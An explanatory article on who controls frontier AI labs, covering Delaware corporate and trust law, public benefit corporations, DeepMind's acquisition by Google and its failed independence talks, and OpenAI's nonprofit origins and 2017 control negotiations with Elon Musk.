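# Who controls an AI lab: nonprofit governance, investors and acquisition by large technology firms

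## What decides who controls an AI company?

Frontier labs build AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Three of the best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. People at all three worried that one large firm, or a group of investors, might alone decide how to build and release very powerful AI, and they looked for ways to prevent it. They tried arrangements ranging from nonprofit ownership to trusts and shares with unusual voting rights. Most of these arrangements adapt ordinary company law, above all the law of Delaware, the US state that is home to most large publicly traded companies, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026).

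Whoever controls an AI company has power over its safety decisions: whether to train a model, how to test it, and whether to release, delay or withdraw it. In late September 2026, for example, OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model amid security concerns, CNA reported. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model, also over security, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

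### The chain of control

In a business corporation, the stockholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive and other managers run the business. At an AI company, those managers decide by default which models to train and when to release them. The legal text *Functions And Powers Of Directors* describes this structure as a triangle with the stockholders at its base. According to Open Casebook, an online law textbook, stockholders have no right to manage the company from day to day.

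A stockholder with 60% of the votes in a lab cannot order an engineer to release a model next week, but can change who runs the lab. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause, and a new board can then hire a new chief executive. A company can slow this down by splitting its directors into up to three classes elected in different years. Stockholders can then remove a director early only for cause, unless the company's charter (its founding document, formally the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. With three equal classes, a hostile majority would need two annual elections to replace most of the board.

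Directors have considerable freedom between elections. They owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for the people or purpose they serve. In an ordinary Delaware company, this means loyalty and care towards the corporation and its stockholders, and courts generally defer to directors who meet that standard, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. Courts would probably defer to a board that held back a model for six months because it feared lawsuits or lost customers. Some large steps, such as amending the charter, also need a stockholder vote.

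A board can also delegate some of its power to a committee of directors, including in principle the power to stop a release. But the committee has only the authority that the board's resolution or the company's bylaws (its internal rules) give it, and under the Delaware Code it cannot amend those bylaws to protect itself. A committee's veto over releases therefore depends on the board, and the board depends on the votes that elect it, so the power to remove directors matters at least as much as the power to block a release.

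### Votes and money are separate things

A share in a company can carry two kinds of rights. Control rights are powers to elect or remove directors and to approve or block major decisions. Economic rights are claims on the company's profits or sale price. Shares usually carry both, but the law does not require it. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lets a company issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers.

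A lab could have 100 ordinary shares and one special share. Under its charter, the ordinary shares receive all the profit, and the special share elects every director. If a technology firm buys 99 of the ordinary shares and the lab pays out $1 million, the firm collects $990,000 and the holder of the special share gets nothing. But the firm has no vote on who the directors are and no seat on the board.

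The firm cannot remove the directors without cause, because when one class of stock elects a director, only that class can vote on such a removal. It also cannot amend the charter by itself. Under the Delaware Code, the board must adopt a resolution proposing an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the board in this example answers to the holder of the special share. If the firm's ordinary shares vote on charter amendments, it can block changes that the board wants, but it cannot start any of its own.

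A charter can reach a similar result by giving a share more or less than one vote. Suppose a lab has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each and a special share with 101 votes. The special share's holder would win every ballot, 101 to 100. But if the lab then issued ten more ordinary shares to raise money, the holder could be outvoted, 110 to 101. Issuing new shares does not weaken an exclusive right to elect directors, so that right is far more useful to a company that expects to keep selling stock.

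Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, holds a single special share of this kind, which carries votes on directors but no economic rights, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by Boston 25 News in November 2026. The nonprofit behind OpenAI owns 26% of the company but appoints every member of its board, according to an article by Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University. Ebrahim wrote that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but the 26% measures its economic rights, while its control depends on who can elect and remove the directors.

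### The legal forms, and what a buyer would need

In an ordinary corporation, the directors serve the company and its stockholders. They may consider employees, customers or the public only to the extent that this advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley. Someone who wants control has to acquire a majority of the voting shares, or reach a deal with the board and win the stockholder vote.

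The duty constrains directors most when the company is for sale. Under a rule named after *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware case, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that his offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached their duty, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum. That somewhat overstates the rule, which applies to directors who have decided to sell. Still, a board that rejects a high offer has to defend the refusal by pointing to the stockholders' long-run financial interests, and not trusting the buyer with the technology is a weak defence unless the board can connect it to those interests.

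A nonprofit has a stated purpose and no owners, and it may not distribute profits to private persons. Its directors serve that purpose and, as Ebrahim points out, cannot take a share of the earnings for themselves. In many nonprofits, the sitting directors choose their own successors. Because a nonprofit has no stock, an outside buyer would have to persuade the board to sell the nonprofit's assets or to give the buyer's people seats. Having no shares to offer investors also makes a nonprofit hard to finance.

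One option is for a nonprofit to control a company that can sell shares. The Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit, owns *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, a for-profit newspaper company. When Health Net, a California health insurer, gave up its nonprofit status in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a nonprofit foundation, which then had majority control. Ebrahim gives both as models that OpenAI could have followed. The nonprofit and the company have separate boards. The nonprofit's directors must serve its mission, while the duties of the company's directors depend on the company's legal form. Investors can share in the profits but typically get no seat on the nonprofit's board. To gain control, a buyer would have to buy the nonprofit's voting rights from a board with a duty to its mission, or wait until the nonprofit no longer holds a majority of the votes.

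A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company use it. Directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. The law gives them broad protection in doing this. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

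No Delaware court had ruled directly on what this means for directors until 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the first such ruling. A private PBC needed money and got it from two existing investors, one of which had two designees on the board. The investors received debt convertible into stock, and conversion would raise their holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, complaining among other things that the committee of directors who negotiated the deal had not properly checked the market for a better one. The court dismissed the claims on 29 July 2026, holding that PBC directors who sell control cannot aim only at the best value for stockholders, because the law requires them to balance stockholders' interests with other interests.

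A PBC board may therefore refuse the highest bidder for the sake of its mission. The ruling does not require it to refuse, though, and in this case it protected directors who had given investors control at a price other stockholders thought too low. PBC status lets directors put safety first, but it does not change who elects them, so somebody else has to make sure they stay willing to do so. A buyer with a majority of the votes can elect new directors, who then decide how to weigh the mission against stockholders' financial interests, and since 2020 a company has not needed a supermajority of its stockholders to drop PBC status.

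A purpose trust can do that job. Trustees normally hold and manage property for a named beneficiary, who can take them to court. A purpose trust has a declared aim instead of a beneficiary. Delaware recognizes such trusts, and a person appointed in the trust's terms can enforce them, under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020). The state gives people wide freedom in designing trusts, and Business Law Today (2019) examined how Facebook used that freedom to establish independent oversight.

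The trustees serve the declared purpose. Their influence over a company depends on what the trust holds, and a trust that owned the special share in the example above would choose the whole board. A buyer would have to persuade the trustees, or find a weakness in the terms for replacing them or amending the trust. Even then, trustees are far removed from the decision to release a model. Gadinis argued that Anthropic's trust cannot make everyday decisions, so trustees who disagree with management have to go to the trouble of removing directors.

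### When a lab becomes a subsidiary

A subsidiary is a company that another company, its parent, controls. If the parent owns all the voting stock, it can dismiss the subsidiary's board at any time and use a new board to replace the lab's leaders, set its budget and dissolve its internal committees. An ethics committee that the lab created before the sale has no standing of its own, because directors chosen by the parent can abolish it.

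A binding instrument can prevent this if changing it requires the consent of someone the parent does not control. A safeguard in the subsidiary's charter is not enough by itself, because the parent picks the board that proposes an amendment and casts the stockholder vote that approves it. A contract between parent and subsidiary has much the same flaw, since the parent can direct both sides. The outsider whose consent is required might be a trust with a special share in the subsidiary, or sellers who kept a contractual right when they gave up their stock.

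### Promises and binding rights

Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock-market listing. The Associated Press noted that the motto was not legally binding, and critics have accused the company of abandoning it. On the day Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but a later chief executive could drop the promise without asking anyone outside the company.

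OpenAI's charter requires the company's board to consider only the mission, and not the interests of shareholders, on questions of safety and security, CNA reports. This is firmer than a promise, because removing the clause would require a board resolution and a stockholder vote. A contract is firmer still in one respect, because the other party has to agree to any change and can sue over a breach. A policy that a board adopts by resolution is closer to a promise, because it binds the managers only until the board changes its mind.

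The strength of any safeguard depends partly on who must agree before it can change and who can sue if the company ignores it. Delaware limits who may sue over a PBC's mission, so very few people may be able to. The wording matters too, because a charter can bind a company to a purpose such as benefiting humanity and still leave the board to decide what counts as a benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if and when the public benefit becomes costly.

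### Why the labs need other people's money

Outside investors may threaten a lab's independence, but no frontier lab outside a large technology company has managed without them, mainly because of the cost of computing. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost 201% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express. A year later the share had fallen to 55%, but the company was still making an operating loss. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated that less than a third of the computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on running Claude for customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use.

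Labs also have to book computing capacity long before they know how much revenue it will bring in. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), citing the company's amended prospectus, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments by November 2026 at $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, about 15% of that total. Much of the money isn't due for years, and fast-growing revenue may cover a good part of it. But Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest computing deals alone would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion amounts to about $68 billion a year.

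Commitments on this scale affect safety decisions even where investors have no vote. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that about 80% of an earlier, smaller total was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A lab with such commitments keeps paying for computing even if it delays a model for six months. Some of the suppliers are also shareholders. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock alongside the listing, which itself raised $81.3 billion.

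A lab that can attract money on these terms has some choice about what it gives up in return, and may be able to sell economic rights while keeping most of the votes. A lab with less bargaining power may have to offer board seats or accept conditions in a contract. It can also sell itself to a company that has the money and the computers, as DeepMind did.

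## What happened to DeepMind's safeguards after Google bought it?

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their lab by attaching conditions to its sale. When those conditions proved weak, they spent years asking Google for a stronger arrangement, and Google eventually refused. Founders of later labs had this case in mind. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, for example, started OpenAI in 2015 partly to keep Google from controlling advanced AI alone.

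### The sale of January 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google confirmed on 26 January 2014 that it was buying the company but would not name the price. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, cited a price of $400 million reported by the news site Re/code. Re/code's sources described the deal as largely a way to acquire talent and said that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led it himself. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), a report by the news agency AFP, gave a range of $400 million to $500 million. Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* later gave a figure of about $650 million.

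DeepMind had little to sell at the time. Its website was a single page, and Hassabis put research ahead of profit. Google could pay for DeepMind's work for years without a product.

Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, said that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised an ethics and safety board. His account appears in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published three years after the sale. He added that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations. However, USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from the Swiss university where Legg took his doctorate, cites analysts who told the Financial Times that Google had offered better terms than Facebook. Both accounts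 could be right if "terms" covered more than the price.

The ethics board is the better documented of the two reported conditions. The Information, a technology news site, reported it on the day of the sale, citing two people familiar with the deal. Other coverage that week, such as The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, relied on the same report, so at first it was the only evidence. Senior people at DeepMind later publicly confirmed that the board existed.

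The evidence for the other condition, a limit on military use, comes from later accounts. Billy Perrigo wrote in TIME in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had obtained a promise from Google never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. Neither company has published the purchase agreement, so outsiders can't check whether the promise was a binding term, how long it was meant to last, or what counted as DeepMind's technology.

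### The ethics board

Tallinn understood that Google had promised a neutral board to oversee DeepMind's operations. According to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, the board, which included Musk, held its only reported meeting in 2015 at his rocket company, SpaceX. By December of that year, Musk had co-founded OpenAI, and its backers included Reid Hoffman, an investor who had also attended the meeting.

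The board could hardly continue in that form, because its members needed to hear DeepMind's confidential plans and two of the people at the meeting were now supporting a competitor. This conflict of interest was hard to avoid. In 2015, few people outside Google both understood advanced AI and had the standing to challenge Page, and some of those people wanted to build advanced AI themselves.

DeepMind sounded more hopeful in public. At a press conference in January 2016, The Guardian asked Hassabis whether the company would release any information about the board. He replied that it had convened and was "progressing very well", and that it was an internal board meant, for now, largely to educate its members. By then the SpaceX meeting had already taken place, and OpenAI had been announced a month earlier. A year later DeepMind was still refusing to say who sat on the board, what it discussed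 or whether it had officially met.

Educating members is also a much smaller job than overseeing a lab. If the board had objected in 2016 to Google using a DeepMind system in its advertising business, none of its known terms would have let it stop Google. The public might never have learned of the objection, because the board's membership and discussions were secret.

The sellers had the best claim to complain. If the purchase agreement required an ethics board, they could in principle have sued Google for failing to provide one. But Google could have answered that it did set up a board, and that the board met. The founders also now worked for Google and depended on it for their budget, so they had good reason to negotiate rather than sue.

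Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, defended the board's slow pace, telling The Guardian that it dealt with long-term issues, so doing the work well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. He also said he knew of no other case in which a small group bought by a large company had set up a mechanism to oversee how the buyer used its inventions. This is a fair defence of a board in its first years, but it is less persuasive once the lab's technology has reached the market. No public record shows that the board ever moved on to real oversight.

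DeepMind was more open about its health work. It set up a separate panel to review projects such as its partnerships with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. It named the panel's members, who included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The panel first met in June 2016 and was due to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Suleyman said its members would be unpaid, have no contract and be free to speak publicly.

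These members could embarrass DeepMind, and no one can show that the main ethics board had even that much power. But they had no control over the company's structure. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind its hospital app would move to Google's new health division, and the panel ended with that change.

### Project Mario

By then DeepMind's founders had been looking for something stronger for about three years. Mallaby traces the independence talks, code-named Project Mario, to the creation of Alphabet in 2015 as a holding company for Google and several smaller businesses. During the reorganization, Google's head of acquisitions suggested that DeepMind could have more independence within the new group.

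One proposal was a board of nine: three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If all nine voted, a decision would need five votes, so none of the three groups could pass one alone. Either company's members would need two of the independents to outvote the other's.

Suppose DeepMind's members want to hold back a model for six months and Alphabet's members want to release it. If two independents favour waiting, the delay passes by five votes to four. If only one does, it fails by the same margin. If one independent stays away and the other two split, the vote is four to four and the motion fails. The lab still can't release the model after a tie if it needs the board's approval, but the managers can release it if they are free to do so unless the board objects.

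Whoever picked the independents, and later their successors, could sway the board without holding a majority of its seats. For example, if each of the three had a 70% chance of siding with DeepMind, and they decided separately, DeepMind would win about 78% of the contested votes. The three-way split would also mean little unless Alphabet gave up its power as parent to replace the board.

Even so, the proposal was far stronger than the ethics board the founders had asked for in 2014, because it would have let outsiders vote on decisions rather than just advise on them. Alphabet could no longer have decided a disputed question alone, and DeepMind's managers would have had to convince the outsiders too.

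The talks later moved to what the founders called a "global interest company", which, as the name suggests, would serve the world at large instead of Alphabet's stockholders. British law has no such form, so lawyers would have had to build one from existing legal structures. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that the founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. In Britain, many charities are companies without shareholders, whose members promise to pay a small sum if the company fails. A lab in that form would have no shares for a parent company to vote.

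Mallaby reports that the founders also lined up money from outside Google. This made their threat to leave more credible and partly answered the objection that nobody else could pay for the lab. But Google owned DeepMind, including its research and software, so outside investors could not buy the lab unless Alphabet agreed to sell. They could have funded a new lab, but the founders would then have had to leave their work behind and persuade their colleagues to follow.

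Google ended the talks in April 2021, more than five years after the first suggestion. Olson's report, published the following month, supports the main outline of Mallaby's account. The details of the negotiations are less certain because they come largely from people who took part. Mallaby's account may give the founders' side more fully than Google's, since he interviewed Hassabis at length.

### Why each side wanted control

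The founders thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Tallinn similarly told The Guardian that giving control of powerful AI to the highest bidder was unlikely to lead to a good outcome, and gave autonomous weapons as an example. The founders also had a practical reason, because they had learned from the ethics board that a promise meant little without a vote to enforce it.

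Google had two main reasons to refuse. It was paying for the lab, and the sums had grown very large. DeepMind's British accounts for 2019 record a loss of £477 million, more than the £400 million Google had reportedly paid for the company. In the same year, a Google subsidiary wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Under the nine-seat board, Google might have kept covering such losses while three outsiders, who had put in no money, held the deciding votes.

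AI had also become central to Google's main business. In 2014 Google could treat DeepMind as a research bet, but by 2021 it expected AI to shape search, advertising and most of its other products. A board that could withhold DeepMind's models could therefore affect the whole group's revenue. Alphabet's directors would have struggled to explain to stockholders why they had given that power away without payment.

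Both sides had reasonable concerns, and a compromise might have met some of them. For example, Alphabet could have kept control of ordinary commercial decisions while people independent of the company held a veto over a short list of dangerous uses. But someone would have had to decide which uses to include, and such a narrow veto would not have given the founders the independence they wanted.

The founders were also negotiating from a weak position. Before the sale, Google needed their consent to buy DeepMind, and Facebook was another potential buyer. Afterwards, Google could keep control of the company by doing nothing. The founders' strongest remaining threat was to leave, and its force depended on how many researchers would go with them.

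### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the talks ended, and Reuters reports that it caught Google off guard. Google had a second, separate AI lab, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean had co-founded in 2011. In 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit and Dean its chief scientist.

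Google DeepMind describes the merger as joining two leading labs in "a single, focused team". The commercial case was strong because Google had been paying for two groups to work on similar problems while a competitor moved ahead. Pichai could approve the merger himself, whereas under the board proposed in Project Mario he would probably have needed the agreement of two of its three independent members.

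The merger gave Hassabis more influence in one respect, because he now ran most of Google's advanced AI work and could shape the models its products used. In 2024 Google moved the team behind the Gemini app, its consumer chatbot, into his unit. According to Google's *The AI opportunity*, this would improve feedback between the teams and speed up the release of new models in the app.

But his influence now came from a management job that Pichai could change. The merger also made it much harder to separate DeepMind from Google. In 2015 the founders could propose independence for a London research lab with its own staff and projects. After 2023 the unit also included Google Brain's researchers and built the models behind Google's main products, so spinning it off would have removed a core part of the company.

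### The limit on military use

The merger also made the reported limit on military use much harder to apply, because people from both labs built Gemini together. If that 2014 promise covered only what DeepMind itself produced, Google could argue that Gemini falls outside it.

Google also published broader AI principles of its own in 2018, after employees protested over a defence contract called Project Maven. The principles ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, but Google removed that language in February 2025. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

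It is unclear whether the deal broke the 2014 promise. Google may have interpreted the terms as allowing it, or the promise may have lapsed or never been binding. No one outside the original deal is known to have a right to enforce the promise, and the founders' side has not sued Google over it.

More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, tried to enlist Dean as an ally and resigned in June after months of internal advocacy failed. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, publicly dismissed the contract's restrictions as "meaningless weasel words".

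Some DeepMind employees in London started a union drive in May. Nolan calls it the first formal attempt to unionize a frontier lab, and says it began because Google had dropped the weapons pledge the year before. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. A recognized union could bargain with Google over pay and conditions, and its members could threaten to strike, but it would have no vote on a military contract.

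If DeepMind had been independent, its leaders could have decided for themselves whether to accept the Pentagon's terms, and they might have refused or signed. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products. OpenAI, which no large technology company owns, signed a deal similar to Google's.

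### The leadership change of August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced on 5 August that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became the unit's chairman and took a new post as Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations. He reports to Pichai as a senior vice president, so Google DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive.

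Google presented the change as a better use of Hassabis's time. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work). Hassabis told staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would work on research and strategy related to the effects of such AI on society, and would have few direct reports. Hassabis also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind.

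But three DeepMind engineers told Nolan anonymously that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that the lab was losing some of its independence by losing its chief executive. One called the change a "small step" in a trend already under way. Another said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

Google rejected this interpretation. Its spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers also played down the change, saying Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day.

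If Peers is right, authority over the lab moved before outsiders heard about it, and the announcement itself changed little in practice. That fits the engineer's account of shifting reporting lines. Three engineers are a small sample of a large organization, and they may have been unhappy for other reasons, including long hours and the loss of colleagues to rivals. Still, nobody disputes that the head of the lab now reports directly to Pichai.

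Commercial pressure is a simpler explanation than a dispute about safety. Google had planned to release its new flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June but still had not done so in August. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) described the model as months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models. Engineers blamed the delay on Google's failure to make coding a priority, and none of the reports suggests that Hassabis was holding the model back because he thought it unsafe. Dean left on the same day with three senior colleagues to found a startup, Discovery Loop, as a public benefit corporation, though Google told Axios that the two moves were unconnected.

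The change still matters for a future disagreement over safety. As chief executive of the lab, Hassabis could have told his own staff to delay a model, and Pichai would have had to overrule him or replace him. As chairman and chief scientist, he can advise against a release, but Google has not announced that either title gives him the power to block one, so he would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai.

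## Why did OpenAI start as a nonprofit and then take investors?

In May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, who was then running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in very young companies, suggested a research project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. OpenAI grew out of that exchange and launched in December.

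These messages became public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles emails from the court record and OpenAI's own posts. The emails are an incomplete guide to the founders' thinking, because both sides had an interest in what they disclosed and the founders also talked by phone and in person. But they are better evidence than the testimony, because the founders wrote them before the lawsuit.

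### What the nonprofit was supposed to achieve

Musk testified that the idea for OpenAI came after a heated argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who dismissed his worries about AI safety and called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. According to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*, he told the jury that he wanted a nonprofit, open-source counterweight to Google. His emails from the time support this. In February 2016 he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and two months later he wrote that the power of AI should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person". The other founders later raised the same objection to control by Musk.

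Altman's first plan, from June 2015, was for a foundation to own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was not obvious how to do that, a board of five people would decide. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He thought the head of the research team should probably not sit on the board.

By November the plan had shrunk to a board of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher they were recruiting from Google, with two outsiders to be added later. Altman also wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts to refer to that rule. The emails do not show whether the founders adopted it. On paper, the rule would have given OpenAI's board a power over releases that DeepMind's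 ethics board is not known to have had, and no investor could have removed the directors.

Musk replied that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, partly because paying researchers in YC stock on top of a nonprofit salary would make their incentives less clear. The founders chose the nonprofit anyway. Its founding document stated that OpenAI was "not organised for the private gain of any person", and the draft announcement described a lab with no obligation to generate financial returns.

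The founders expected this to help with hiring too. Greg Brockman, an engineer who became OpenAI's first technology chief, hoped it would enter the field as "a neutral group" that researchers elsewhere would want to work with. The mission persuaded people to accept less than they could earn elsewhere. The first offer letters had a salary of $175,000 and a small stake in Y Combinator's startups, while one recruit had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. But on the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day.

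Openness was also partly a recruiting tool. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that sharing all research was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term because it attracted people. He added that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from the technology. Musk replied "Yup", which weakens any claim that the founders had promised him permanent open-source releases.

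While OpenAI's needs were small, it could turn down conditions it disliked. In September 2016, Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million, on the condition, among others, that OpenAI promote Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the proposal made him feel nauseous. Within days, Microsoft had agreed to a $50 million version that required no promotion and that either side could end at any time.

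### The cost estimates of 2017

In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why the lab needed far more computing power. A large cluster of processors had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at once, so a university group with a few machines could compete on any single experiment. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, which could then be a hundred times bigger without taking much longer. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster that could keep a lab competitive had become 10 to 100 times larger.

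A month later he gave specific figures. OpenAI had about 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He guessed that Google Brain had around 100,000. The expansion would cost at most $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. He also wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially each year, though he believed less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately produce artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

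Donors could have covered the first year's bill of $18 million or less, but not many years of exponentially growing costs. OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) reports that the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. These are OpenAI's own figures in a dispute with Musk, its largest early donor. The donations total roughly $135 million, and Sutskever's $10 billion was about 74 times that.

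OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding at its launch. Musk had pressed for that figure because the $100 million that Altman and Brockman planned to raise would sound "hopeless" next to Google's spending. He had promised to cover whatever others did not, but he gave about $38 million, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Even the full $1 billion would have covered only a tenth of Sutskever's estimate for hardware.

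The founders disagreed about how much more they could raise from donors. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. One prospective donor had hinted at giving a larger sum, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, but he had not committed. By January Brockman was reporting some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments.

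### Musk's terms for a for-profit company

Brockman reported in July 2017 that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at the start but might no longer be. Brockman said that he and Sutskever agreed. He planned to run OpenAI as a nonprofit until the end of the year, then as a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and then, at an unspecified date, as a government project. In August an OpenAI system beat top human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step.

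The negotiations that followed were mainly about control. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) recounts that Musk demanded a majority of the equity and wanted to be chief executive. According to a message from the time, he insisted on 50–60% of the shares. In mid-September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., as the proposed new company.

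In an email that same week, Musk proposed a board to which his investment would entitle him to appoint four directors. The common stockholders would elect three, in practice Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. With 16 directors, his four appointees would hold a quarter of the votes, which he said was the least he would be comfortable with.

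All but one of the existing directors would have had to approve each new director, so any two could have blocked a candidate. Once Musk had filled his four seats, his appointees could have rejected every candidate and kept their four-to-three majority indefinitely. The other three directors could not have removed them, because the same rule applied to removals. Musk may have intended to dilute his control, but the terms let him decide whether that happened. His email also gave the nonprofit no seats on the new company's board.

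Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. According to notes by Musk's associate Shivon Zilis on a conversation in August, they were willing to give Musk almost full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. But they insisted on a guarantee that power would be shared after two or three years, whatever happened to the founders, so that no one person would have absolute control of AGI.

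On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want it, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him, and they feared he would keep it as the company got closer to success. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They answered that once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual, so a threat to leave would have little effect.

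They also reminded him that they had founded OpenAI because they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". It therefore made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Their objection applied to anyone who could not be outvoted or removed, whether or not Musk was a worse person than Hassabis or Page. A better structure would work even if they had misjudged him.

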